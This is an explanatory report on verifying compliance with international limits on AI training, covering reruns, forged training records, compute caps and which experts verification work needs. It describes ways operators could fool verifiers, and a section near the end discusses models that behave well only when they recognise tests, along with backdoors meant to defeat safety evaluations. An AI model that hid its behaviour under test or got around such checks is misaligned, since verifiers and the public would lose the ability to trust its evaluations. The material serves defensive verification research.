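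Emulation is slow, but sampling limits how much work has to be rerun. Counting only the raw arithmetic, three server processors could rerun the 3,200 requests in a day. Cankaya expects that imitating the order of addition would multiply that by at least ten, to about 30 processors, or a few thousand under the most pessimistic assumptions about text length and sample size.

#### An extra request in the batch

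An operator can hide work by misreporting the batch size. It might declare that a chip processed eight requests together when it also processed a ninth of the operator's own. Cankaya tested whether a verifier could detect this by replaying the work on a different type of chip without the emulator. A change in the batch size was no more visible than the difference between the chips (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.08), whereas a change in the quantisation format stood out (26.7).

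An exact rerun is better but still misses some changes. Neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the prefill results. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the one Cankaya was checking. In a batch of eight, an operator could therefore report the correct batch size, replace one customer's request with hidden work, and leave no trace in the other seven. The verifier can deal with this by making the operator record whole batches and rerunning every request in them.

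Software developers are making the batch size harder to detect. The AI company DeepSeek uses kernels for its V4 model that give the same result at any batch size, and reports that they are only slightly slower, while an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab reduced speed by about 20 per cent. Such kernels make reruns simpler, but they also remove the trace that a ninth request would leave. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators to use kernels whose results depend on the batch size. Drafting that requirement would take someone who understands how chips add numbers.

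### Getting the right answers from fewer chips than declared

A perfect match shows that the answers are genuine, but not how many chips it took to produce them. An operator that overstates this number can use the spare chips for forbidden training. According to Baker and colleagues, the operator could declare the same job twice, submit code full of operations that the chips never performed, or design a model whose answers it can predict without running it. The verifier can look for duplicates and require the activations to match as well as the answers. Padded code is the hardest to detect, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking for it with a compiler and an AI model that reads code.

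The operator may not need a trick. One way to account for a site's time is to convert declared operations into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose the verifier assumes 40 per cent, but the operator's engineers have reached 50 per cent without disclosing it. Work that seems to require all 10,000 chips at a site then needs only 8,000, which leaves more than enough chips for the illustrative forbidden run.

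Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that the verifier assume high utilisation. An honest but less efficient operator could not then account for all its chip-hours, so they suggest offering it technical help to reach the assumed level. Estimating the highest utilisation achievable for a given model and cluster is a task for machine-learning systems engineers. An error of ten percentage points in either direction could hide a violation or lead to a false accusation.

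### Rerunning parts of a training run

Each update in a training run depends on all the earlier ones, so an operator can't deliver the run to the trusted cluster as separate questions and answers. The usual solution is to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and rerun the steps between two of them. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed this before anyone applied it to treaties. The operator hashes the checkpoints and the training data, and the verifier repeats the steps between checkpoints of its choice.

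Shavit adapted a later version of the idea, called proof-of-learning, to training limits. In his design, the operator's chips keep traces of the weights, and the operator has to match every trace to a record of the data, settings and checkpoints that would have produced it. A trace that matches no record would reveal a hidden run. This ties the record to the hardware, but it depends on firmware that the operator can't alter.

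The amount of recomputation depends on the length of the stretches between checkpoints. Suppose an operator saves 1,000 checkpoints over a run of 10²⁵ operations, and the verifier reruns 45 stretches, enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch if 5 per cent are false. The rerun takes 4.5 × 10²³ operations, or about 130 days on a trusted cluster of 100 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. With 10,000 checkpoints, the stretches are a tenth as long and the rerun takes about 13 days, but the operator has to store 10,000 terabytes instead of 1,000 if each checkpoint takes up a terabyte.

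*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, reduces how much the operator must store. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the operator combines the hashes of its checkpoints into a single hash that commits it to all of them. The random choice of stretches depends on information that didn't exist before the commitment, such as the next block of a blockchain. The operator keeps the chosen stretches and deletes the rest. But developers of large language models typically go through most of their data only once or a few times, so one epoch could be most of the run, and the operator would need to commit more often to save much storage.

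*SciCheck* also measures agreement when rounding prevents an exact match. It divides the distance between the rerun's final weights and the declared final weights by the distance the weights moved during the stretch. If the weights moved 10 units and the rerun ended 0.01 units from the declared position, the ratio is 0.001. The ratio should be small for an honest stretch but not for one the operator never computed.

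#### Records of training that never happened

Rerunning random stretches of a training record can miss a forgery that is false at only one point. An operator could train a forbidden model, then splice the end of its record onto the beginning of an innocent one. Every stretch would be genuine except the one containing the splice. If the record has 1,000 stretches and the verifier reruns 45 at random, it has a 4.5 per cent chance of picking that one.

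*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) therefore combines a few reruns with tests that take little enough compute to apply to every stretch. One plots how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, since a join would probably show up as a jump. Another looks for odd values in the model's error on data held back from training. A third relies on the fact that models tend to remember the most recent data best. If a checkpoint shows no sign of this for the data the operator says it has just used, the record is suspect. Baker and colleagues, who describe these defences, add that the verifier can require a random starting point and data order, which would break any forgery that depends on a carefully chosen order.

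Training data can't be put in random order when the model generates it while learning, as in some forms of reinforcement learning. The more developers rely on such methods, the less this defence protects. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generates the data, but this defence is less certain.

The operator could also put the fraud into the code. A "training" program might ignore the gradient and overwrite the weights with values stored in the supposed data. A rerun would reproduce the declared checkpoint exactly, because the verifier would be running the same program. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator submit separate code for calculating the error, calculating the gradient, and updating the weights using only current and past gradients. The verifier can then replace the gradient code with its own trusted function and check that the results agree. To cheat,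 the operator would have to make a genuine gradient calculation produce the weights it wanted, which is much harder.

All these tests are rules of thumb. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have tried them in only a few experiments and that someone may yet invent an attack that passes them all. They would prefer a method with a theoretical guarantee, but no one has found one.

#### Auditing fine-tuning block by block

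*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, the most fully tested system for checking training. It is built for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on new data. A trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor has too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the work into blocks by layers and training steps. One block might cover 4 layers for 16 steps. The numbers at a block's edges determine everything inside it, so the operator records only those. If every block is correct and neighbouring blocks agree at their shared edges, the whole run is correct.

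For AFTUNE's largest model, with 14 billion parameters, recording slowed training by 11 to 28 per cent, and checking one block took between half a minute and two minutes. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger language models, which is encouraging. The storage figures are also encouraging. AFTUNE kept at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a billion examples would fill about 87,000 terabytes, less than a tenth of the yearly maximum for the network tap at a site with 100,000 chips, though a larger model would need more storage per example.

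The chance of detection depends on how much the operator falsified. If it skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5 per cent of the blocks gave an 87 per cent chance of catching it. If it altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step, the customer had to check half the blocks for an even chance of catching it. The difficulty of detecting small changes is a bigger problem for a customer who fears sabotage than for a verifier enforcing a limit on operations, because hiding a large training run means falsifying a large amount of work.

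Jin and colleagues also measured whether an operator could hide changes within the tolerance for rounding. In training, a harmful change to the weights had to be orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding errors. But in inference, errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, were about as large as changes that could alter the model's output. They recommend at least 32-bit numbers for inference, which would double the memory an operator needs for the same model. An exact rerun like Cankaya's would avoid the extra memory.

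#### The distance to a frontier run

AFTUNE's timings come from stretches of 2,048 examples, which the 14-billion-parameter model processed in less than two minutes without recording, while a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. AFTUNE also relies on trusted execution environments, so a treaty would probably need a jointly guarded cluster instead. Shavit's proposal is a design with open problems.

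Cankaya emulated only inference, so the exact method doesn't yet extend to training either. The backward pass uses atomic operations in several common kernels, and combining gradients from many chips can introduce more. These operations can make results differ between runs. Deterministic alternatives exist, and DeepSeek's engineers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. An operator could therefore probably make a large training run exactly repeatable.

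### Zero-knowledge proofs

All these methods need a trusted machine to repeat the work. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need. The operator would send a mathematical proof that a certain model gives a certain output, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the model's weights or running the model.

In one common approach, the operator turns the calculation into equations between whole numbers and combines them into polynomials, two of which are identical exactly when every step was correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. The verifier compares the two at one point chosen at random out of p, so the chance that it misses an error is at most d/p. With a degree of one million and 2 × 10¹⁸ possible points, that is less than one in a trillion. Additional cryptography keeps the weights secret and prevents the operator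 from changing them after it has seen the chosen point.

Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, those times extrapolate to about 23 days for the commitment and 18 days for the proof. In 2025 another system, designed to handle many kinds of model, took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to Karvonen and colleagues. At that rate, proving the 3,200 answers of 600 tokens in Cankaya's example would take one such system about 160 years. Cankaya wrote in June 2026 that the performance of these proofs had improved significantly, but gave no newer figure.

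Proofs of training are further from practical use. Jin and colleagues cite one system for fine-tuning, which requires so much computation that it is restricted to a technique that trains only a small portion of the parameters. Even a proof that took little computation would show only that the declared output follows from the declared model, not how many chips were busy or what the others were doing. The operator and the verifier also have to agree on exactly how to round each number before there is a definite computation to prove, so this branch of cryptography depends on the same knowledge of chip arithmetic as the emulator.

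### Model internals, chip arithmetic and cryptography

Activation-DiFR uses activations, the same numbers that an interpretability researcher studies, and she would know how to read them out of a running model. But the method compresses them with a random matrix and works regardless of what they represent. The useful part of her experience is knowing where activations sit in the software, how much they vary between honest runs, and which changes to a model affect them. *DiFR* has six authors, four of whom did the work at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, so people from that background can contribute here.

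Few of them could have written the emulator without learning a lot first. It failed to match until Cankaya modelled details such as a compiler merging a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. This work needs specialists in numerical computing and chip programming, a small group even within machine-learning systems engineering. Recomputation mostly uses standard cryptography, such as ready-made hashes and commitments, but zero-knowledge proofs for large models need research cryptographers.

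The tests for forged training records are the best candidate so far for a contribution from alignment research. Nobody knows which tests are enough. To find out, researchers need to invent forgeries that reproduce a normal learning curve, normal memory of recent data and plausible gradients without the declared training. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from the search for backdoors in software. They think the verifier's task is easier than finding backdoors in general, because the verifier needs to catch only those active in the sampled work, not those that might be triggered later. A researcher who has studied how models change during training, and how someone could tamper with that process, would start with more relevant knowledge than a cryptographer or a chip programmer.

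## Judging whether the declared work is allowed

A perfect rerun shows that an operator did the work it declared. The verifier must still decide whether the rule permits that work, which is Goal 1B. Suppose inspectors have confirmed that 10,000 chips spent 30 days training a particular language model, and they hold its code and data. Under some rules they could decide the case with a calculator. Under others they would have to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. Four possible rules show the range:

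- a cap on the total computation in a training run
- "inference only"
- "no research of this kind"
- "only this model, which has passed agreed tests".

Baker and colleagues restate many rules of this sort as properties of models, data and code. They argue that most of the verifier's work is the same for all of these rules, because the verifier first has to identify which models, data and code the operator used. The later steps depend on how the rule is worded. A few rules don't require this identification. For example, if an agreement only limits how many chips each party may own, the verifier can ignore what the chips are doing and concentrate on finding hidden ones.

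### Counting operations against a cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and want to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task. Under their draft, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The cap is lower, at 10²³ operations, for "post-training", which means training an existing model further. They describe these numbers as guesses that need more study.

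If the 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 per cent utilisation, the 30-day run comes to

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is ten times the cap, which the chips would have passed before the end of the third day. The verifier can check the figure against the declared model. Running a model takes two operations per weight for each token, and training triples that, so the total is roughly 6 × weights × tokens. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which agrees with the count from the chips. If the operator had declared only 1.5 trillion tokens, the run would come to 9 × 10²³ operations and look legal, but more than nine-tenths of the chips' work would be unexplained.

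#### What counts as an operation, and as a run

The parties have to agree on which operations to count. Baker and colleagues distinguish the operations a model requires from those the hardware performs. Training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and computes them again during the backward pass, because storing and fetching them would be slower. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform four operations for every three the model requires. A run that requires 8 × 10²³ operations would then take about 1.07 × 10²⁴ on the chips, so it would break the limit only if the repeats counted. The draft refers to operations "done", which suggests that repeats count, but a treaty would have to make this explicit.

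Number formats cause a similar problem, since a 32-bit operation is more work than an 8-bit one. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and exceeds the cap. The same number of 8-bit operations counts as 6 × 10²³, so an operator can't lower its count by converting them to 16-bit equivalents.

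It is also unclear where a run begins and ends. Ansari lists distillation, fine-tuning and training split across reporting boundaries as ways around existing thresholds, and notes that the EU's AI Act and the US executive order of October 2023 both relied on figures the developers reported themselves. In distillation, a small model is trained on the output of a large one. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 2 × 10²⁴ operations to generate ten trillion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters would need 6 × 10²³ to train on them. The draft defines training as computation that optimises a model's parameters, so generating the tokens would seem not to count, although it takes more computation than training on them.

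As worded, the draft limits the operations in each run, not a model's total, so an operator could also train a model with 9 × 10²³ operations and then put it through ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² each. But all these runs would need approval, so inspectors could stop the sequence if they had recorded which weights each run started from. The same records would help with a run divided between two sites, because the sites must repeatedly synchronize their copies of the weights.

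These questions need systems engineers, auditors and careful drafters. An alignment researcher would contribute little to the count, because none of the answers depends on what the model has learned.

An alignment researcher would have more to contribute to choosing the cap. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and the amount changes as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²² operations would produce what takes 10²⁴ today. By their calculation, 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, and their draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. The draft therefore provides for tests of newly trained models so that officials can see whether to lower the thresholds. People who evaluate models would need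 to design those tests, but that work is separate from checking whether an operator stayed under the cap.

### "Inference only"

Under this rule, the verifier has to show that nobody is changing a model's weights. It can use power readings and reruns to do this. Scher and Thiergart note that temporary access to the operator's code would help the verifier interpret the readings by supplying correctly labelled examples of the operator's own work.

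They consider another method especially promising, which is to limit the connections between chips so that large-scale training becomes impractical. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have fast links within the group but a slow link to everything else. Suppose the outside link carries one gigabit a second. At four bytes per token, it could transmit about 31 million tokens a second, more than enough for a chatbot's answers. A training update for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 200 gigabytes and would take 27 minutes to cross the link. A run with 100,000 updates would take five years for transmission alone. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits of this kind.

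The limit doesn't prevent training inside the group. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 chips could perform 10²² operations in a little over two days, enough for substantial fine-tuning, and 10²⁴ in about seven and a half months. Operators could also work around the limit by compressing their updates or exchanging them less often. Choosing a safe link speed therefore takes the same knowledge of distributed training as deciding how small a cluster can be and still matter.

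An "inference only" rule also doesn't restrict what people use existing models for. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They accepted this gap because it wasn't obvious that the models of August 2025 could advance such research much. Someone has to repeat that judgement for each new generation of models, and an engineer who measures link speeds can't make it.

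### "No research of this kind"

Scher and colleagues combine their cap with limits on research, since better algorithms would otherwise make the cap obsolete. The draft restricts work on making general-purpose models substantially more capable or cheaper to train, on training outside monitored sites, and on designing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, is still allowed if it doesn't advance general capabilities.

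#### Reading the code

Before any run above 10²² operations, the operator must hand over all its training code and data, under supervision and with protection against copying. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an agreed whitelist.

With a whitelist, an inspector only has to decide whether a method is the same as an approved one, not whether it could lead towards superintelligence. That still takes skill. Suppose the code contains a standard optimiser with one extra term in the formula that updates the weights. The term might correct a numerical fault, or it might be a new algorithm that halves the cost of training. Someone who has trained large models could propose a short experiment to find out, while a cryptographer could confirm only that the operator ran this code. An alignment researcher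 with enough experience training models could do this work, but an engineer who has spent years trying to make models more capable would probably do it better.

#### Reading the data

No inspector can read trillions of tokens, so Baker and colleagues suggest several automated checks, though they consider none sufficient alone. The verifier can compare token frequencies with those in ordinary text, or trace a random sample of the data to its claimed sources. It can measure how well a trusted model predicts the data, since poor predictions suggest that the data differs from that model's training data. It can also have an AI model look for suspicious material. If an operator disguised biological sequences as something else, for example, the team would need a biologist more than an alignment researcher or a security engineer.

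The wording of a data rule can matter more than who does the checking. Baker and colleagues hold that their methods can verify a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. If a rule caps biological sequences at a tenth of the data, checking a few thousand random documents will show whether an operator is well over the cap. If the rule bans such sequences, an operator could hide 10,000 documents containing them among a billion, and a random sample of 3,200 would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including one.

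#### Research away from the chips

People can also do forbidden research on a whiteboard or an ordinary computer. The draft relies on interviews, monitoring of where researchers work, and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations to detect this. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, so tracking many of them may be feasible. They concede that a few people developing a different approach to AI on common hardware would be much harder to find.

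Alignment research could be among the hardest cases to judge. Suppose a team invents a training method that makes models more honest. The method would change the weights, so the operator could use it above 10²² operations only after officials had added it to the whitelist. The officials would need to know whether the method works and whether it also makes models more capable. An alignment researcher has knowledge about these questions that a general machine-learning engineer may lack.

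### "Only this model, which has passed agreed tests"

Scher and Thiergart divide this problem into three parts. The verifier has to make sure that the operator submits the right model, that neither side can steal from or interfere with the other during the test, and that the test measures what it is supposed to.

The parties can largely solve the first two with methods already described. The verifier hashes the weights and code at the time of the test, then checks by recomputation that the answers customers receive come from the same model. Baker and colleagues warn, however, that an operator's code could send safety-related questions to a different, safer model. If that code is part of the declaration, a rerun will reproduce the switch and report a match, so someone has to read the code and ask why it contains a second model.

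Secrecy also limits which tests are possible. The verifier wants to hide the questions, because an operator that knows them can train its model to pass. The operator wants as little information as possible to leave the secured machine. Both can accept a fixed test that returns only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues note that confidentiality is harder to protect when people test a model interactively, choosing each question after seeing the last answer. Interpretability researchers usually work this way, so a treaty might exclude the method most likely to find something unexpected.

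### When a model behaves differently under test

The case for alignment expertise is strongest when every other check has succeeded. Even if the chips are where they should be, the records are genuine and the model being served is the one that passed the tests, that model may behave well only because it recognises tests. The verifier would then have certified a dangerous model, and better hardware would not have prevented the mistake.

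Sampling has worked in every earlier step because inspection doesn't change the thing inspected. A false record stays false whether or not the verifier picks it, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model would give dangerous help in 1 per cent of the situations a test covers. A test of 300 questions would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing this. If the model recognises 95 per cent of the questions as a test and behaves well on those, the verifier would see dangerous help in only 0.05 per cent of answers, and would need about 6,000 questions for the same chance of detection. If the model recognises them all, no number of questions is enough. The verifier doesn't know what share the model recognises, and estimating it is a problem for people who study deception in AI systems.

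An operator could cause this deliberately, and Baker and colleagues mention training data designed to create a learned backdoor that undermines safety tests. It could also arise in training without anyone intending it, in which case an honest operator would be as mistaken as the verifier. Scher and colleagues point to documented cases in which current models lied to users or exploited loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that training can produce unwanted behaviour but not that a model would get through a treaty's tests undetected. Still, it makes a pass on those tests alone hard to rely on.

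Alignment researchers may not be able to provide the missing assurance either. According to Scher and colleagues, researchers can sometimes identify features inside a model that correspond to particular inputs, but most of its workings remain opaque. Scher and Thiergart expect that many important properties may stay unverifiable even if the security problems are solved, because the science of evaluation is so new. A rule that depends on these tests therefore needs alignment expertise, but might not work even then.

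The verifier can avoid part of the problem by judging answers the model has already given to real users. The operator has committed to those records, so the model can't improve its behaviour once the verifier has chosen a sample. This would catch frequent misbehaviour, but it would probably miss a model that misbehaves only when one rare opportunity arises. It also finds harm only after it has occurred.

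### Avoiding these judgements, and the cost

Negotiators can instead write a rule that doesn't depend on predicting a model's behaviour. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but chose to limit operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and Thiergart thought an ideal agreement might require international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe, but substituted a cap on training because AI safety was too poorly understood.

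Simple rules fit the danger less closely, so they forbid some harmless work and allow some that may be dangerous.

| Rule | Harmless work it could block | Dangerous work it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training operations | A large model for weather or medicine | A small model trained by a much better method |
| Inference only | Retraining a model to correct a fault | An existing model that helps to design its successor |
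| Only the tested model | A safer model still waiting for its tests | A model that behaves well only when tested |

The cap of 10²⁴ operations would restrict AI development considerably. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Training one of them, DeepSeek-V3, took about three times as many operations as the cap allows. People could go on using these models, but anyone who wanted to train another on that scale would need a special exemption, even for a purpose everyone considered safe. The draft also requires operators to switch chips off if the verifier can't tell what the chips are doing, so permitted work would also have to stop if the verifier lacked the technology to check it.

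Even this draft requires some judgement. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors read code, and officials can pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The parties could avoid these judgements by banning all training above 10²² operations, but then nobody could legally train a model that would take 16 H100s more than about a week. They could soften the ban with exemptions, which the draft allows for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, but someone would then have to judge whether a large "medical" model was really a general-purpose one.

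Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until it is safe to lift. The conditions they suggest include a mature alignment field that has been solving such problems for years, and established agreement that its methods work. Under a simple cap, the parties could do most inspections without alignment researchers, but would need them to decide when the cap could end.

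## Whom employers and funders look for

Judged task by task, verifying a simple cap on training seems to need few alignment researchers. Employers and funders can offer a separate check on that conclusion because they see which gaps hold up their own projects. Abbey Chaver's *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* states most directly what the field lacks. Chaver, a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), looked for where information security could do most to prevent an AI catastrophe.

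### A funder's list of shortages

Secure compute verification is one of five problems that Chaver picks out as important and neglected. The others are protecting models from theft and tampering, controlling who may use dangerous models, getting useful work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and stopping AI systems that run without permission. Her review must date from between November 2025, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, and 14 February 2026, when an archived copy of her page on the forum LessWrong already listed it. She calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and says it isn't an official position of Coefficient Giving.

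She names three main shortages, which apply to all five problems. The field lacks mid-career security engineers who have worked for a leading AI company, a very large cloud provider or a national security organisation. It also lacks people with deep experience of machine-learning systems, especially infrastructure and hardware, and people who can persuade governments or industry to adopt a solution, for instance by writing technical standards.

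Alignment researchers don't appear on this list because Chaver's review was about information security. Before comparing the problems, she left out work that relies on heavy machine-learning research, such as interpretability and experiments on scheming AI. The absence of alignment researchers therefore doesn't show that verification has no use for them.

A companion piece, *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, is better evidence because it lists relevant backgrounds for each problem separately. For protecting models from tampering, these include research on backdoors, and for stolen or openly released models, they include machine-learning research on preventing misuse. For verification, the backgrounds are data-centre and hardware security, low-level experience of AI workloads, and intelligence work. Since the piece lists machine-learning research for other problems, its omission here suggests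 that the author didn't think it relevant to verification. One suggested project, a tool to confirm that declared work complies with an agreement, fits the verification list less well. Its sample rules are "only inference", a threshold on training, and no automated AI research. Engineers could specify a test for the threshold, but someone would first have to decide what counts as AI research before anyone could test for that.

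Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the five problems on her shortlist, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full time. She counts 20 to 30 contributors to verification at data centres, including protection of the verifier's own tools. If they spend the same share of their time on it as the others do, that is about 7 to 15 full-time researchers, and one more would increase the total by around a tenth. These numbers are rough because Chaver listed organisations and guessed how many people at each were contributing, and she expects that she missed independent and unpublished work.

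### Is it easier to learn AI or security?

*AI security*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says it is much easier for a security professional to learn about AI than for an AI specialist to learn security quickly. The necessary knowledge of AI is mostly conceptual, and people can teach it to themselves. Learning to think like an attacker takes long practice, and the guide argues that the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to do so. It adds that most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on experience of security, and that some propose ideas without realising that security engineers have already worked on them.

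If this is right, an interpretability researcher who moves to verification brings knowledge of AI, the half of the expertise that is easier to get. But the argument depends on what "knowledge of AI" means. A conceptual understanding of training is probably enough to design a tamper-evident enclosure, but it would not have been enough to write Cankaya's emulator or to spot the optimiser update in disguised training. 80,000 Hours seems to recognise the difference, since its list of the most acute needs includes "the rare person" who combines deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine-learning systems. The other needs on the list are infrastructure security, verification and hardware.

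Someone could start from either side of that combination, but 80,000 Hours gives no data on how long each route takes. Hardware is probably the slowest part to learn. *AI hardware*, an older 80,000 Hours guide, says that the most useful expertise takes some years of studying or working with hardware, and that industry jobs typically require a degree in computer engineering. For people early in their careers, the newer guide recommends quickly becoming expert in something narrow, such as one type of hardware verification. That seems more realistic for a researcher changing fields than becoming a general security engineer. Coefficient Giving may also fund retraining, since Chaver invites people who want to "close skill gaps before applying" for jobs to ask for a grant.

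### What the vacancies ask for

Few employers advertise posts in verification, and those that do want different kinds of people. Lucid Computing builds computing clusters whose owners can prove cryptographically where and how a workload ran. Its *Member of Technical Staff* would write systems software in languages such as Rust or C and work on cryptography, hardware security, tools for AI chips, infrastructure or networking. Its *Hardware Engineer* would build the software for attestation and trusted execution, analyse chip kernels, and work with chip makers on security.

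Amodo's *Field Specialist* (June 2026) would lead projects on hardware for verifying AI systems. The company most wants a background in electronics, physics or a similar field, and experience building hardware. It would also prefer some exposure to AI safety, AI governance or security research, and a security researcher with no background in alignment could meet that preference.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked mainly on alignment until 2023, is especially interested in applicants with a strong background in AI safety for its role of *Technical Governance Researcher*. It also wants them to have experience of compute governance or policy, or to be strong generalists in AI safety. It requires no degree and considers engineering experience with advanced models a "bonus". The researcher would spend most days reading, writing and in meetings, and might draft policies,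 brief officials or test models.

In December 2025 MIRI also announced an eight-week fellowship, partly to find full-time staff. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) say that strong applicants care deeply about existential risk, have done research or policy work, and can work alone for long stretches on subjects that are both technical and political.

| Post | Wanted most | Also helpful | No mention of |
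|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid Computing, technical staff | Systems programming; cryptography, hardware security, chip tools, infrastructure or networking | Nothing further listed | Alignment research, policy experience |
| Lucid Computing, hardware engineer | Attestation, trusted execution, analysis of chip kernels | Nothing further listed | Alignment research, policy experience |
| Amodo, field specialist | Electronics or physics; building hardware; explaining it to outsiders | Secure hardware, cryptography, AI safety, compute governance | Experience of training or running large models |
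| MIRI, researcher | AI safety, with compute governance, policy or general research | Engineering on advanced models or the systems beneath them | Security engineering, cryptography |
| MIRI, fellow | Concern about existential risk; research or policy experience; independence | Nothing further listed | Security engineering, alignment research |

None of the five posts explicitly calls for interpretability or the study of deception. MIRI comes closest, since its ideal generalist has an overview of different approaches to AI safety, but an overview isn't the same as skill in one of them.

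The blanks in the table are weaker evidence than the entries. Both descriptions from Lucid Computing are short summaries that an AI system wrote for a jobs board, and the company's full advertisements may ask for more. Copying by job boards can also harden a preference into a requirement. Built In, which carries MIRI's advertisement, lists a strong background in AI safety under "skills required", whereas MIRI's own text says only that it is "especially excited" about such applicants. (The same page describes MIRI as a startup that makes AI-powered creative tools.)

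### Building devices and designing agreements

These employers differ largely because they produce different things. Chaver describes three stages by which a security idea comes into use. A policy research organisation defines the problem and proposes a strategy, a technical organisation turns the proposal into something that works, and then industry standards or regulation spread it. MIRI's governance team works mostly at the first stage, and Lucid Computing and Amodo at the second.

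Amodo's advertisement shows how one kind of work leads to the other. New recruits first write scenarios of how AI could develop and look for points where someone could intervene. They work out which claims about AI systems someone would need to check for each intervention, then turn those claims into an engineering problem, a specification and a work plan. For a halt on training, the scenario might be that one government secretly trains a model on chips it has declared as serving customers. The claim to check would be that those chips did only the declared work, and the engineering problem might be to record the site's traffic so that neither side can alter the record unnoticed.

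An alignment researcher could contribute a good deal to deciding which claim to check, because she has views on which developments are dangerous and which evidence would be reassuring. Once the claim is fixed, the engineer building the recorder can mostly ignore why anyone wanted it checked. But a mistake in choosing the claim is serious. If the dangerous work needs only a few hundred chips, a recorder designed for huge training runs solves the wrong problem, however well it works.

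Some engineering teams also recruit researchers, and some alignment organisations support engineering work. Amodo's general application for its verification team is open to electrical, firmware and machine-learning engineers, governance researchers and technical writers. Cankaya built his emulator while working at MIRI. MATS trains alignment researchers, and its *Lucid Computing* describes a placement with the company's founders. Fellows there might attack the security of trusted execution environments, test how a third party could confirm which model ran, or work out what evidence a regulator would need. For an interpretability researcher, this placement is probably the most direct route from a familiar institution into building devices.

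The University of Oxford set up the Hardware AI Governance Lab, part of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, to bring together specialists in computer architecture and AI governance. The lab aims to turn policy ideas into hardware designs and then early prototypes, and it planned to release its first design in late 2026. Its 16 listed members include Harack, Ilhan, Shih, Thiergart and Cankaya, whose work appears in earlier sections. The lab lists no vacancies, so its description shows which fields its founders wanted to combine but not what they would require of a recruit.

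### Reading an advertisement for skill and for habit

A job advertisement is usually a more reliable guide to the work than to who would do it best. The duties have to match what the employer needs done, but the qualifications it asks for also reflect whom it already employs, whom it trusts and where it has found good people before.

Brewer and Barnett suggest eight projects for MIRI's fellowship. Fellows could study how to distinguish training from other work when the operator is trying to hide it, whether today's chips are secure enough for a treaty, how to limit the connections between groups of chips, or how to monitor chip production. The other four projects cover building confidence between states, the legal powers of the US president, the role of companies and other non-state bodies, and AI incidents that might change public opinion. A signal analyst, a hardware-security engineer,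 an industrial inspector and a lawyer could each lead at least one of the eight. As described, none of the projects requires a technique from alignment research.

MIRI wants a background in AI safety for its permanent posts, perhaps partly for the skills it brings, since the role includes working out how AI systems could cause large-scale harm and which rules would still be adequate for systems smarter than people. But MIRI also wants staff who broadly share its values and its goal of an "off switch" for AI, and a history in AI safety is a convenient sign that they do. That history also makes conversation easier in an organisation that spent years on alignment. Neither shared values nor easier conversation implies that the verification work would fail without alignment expertise.

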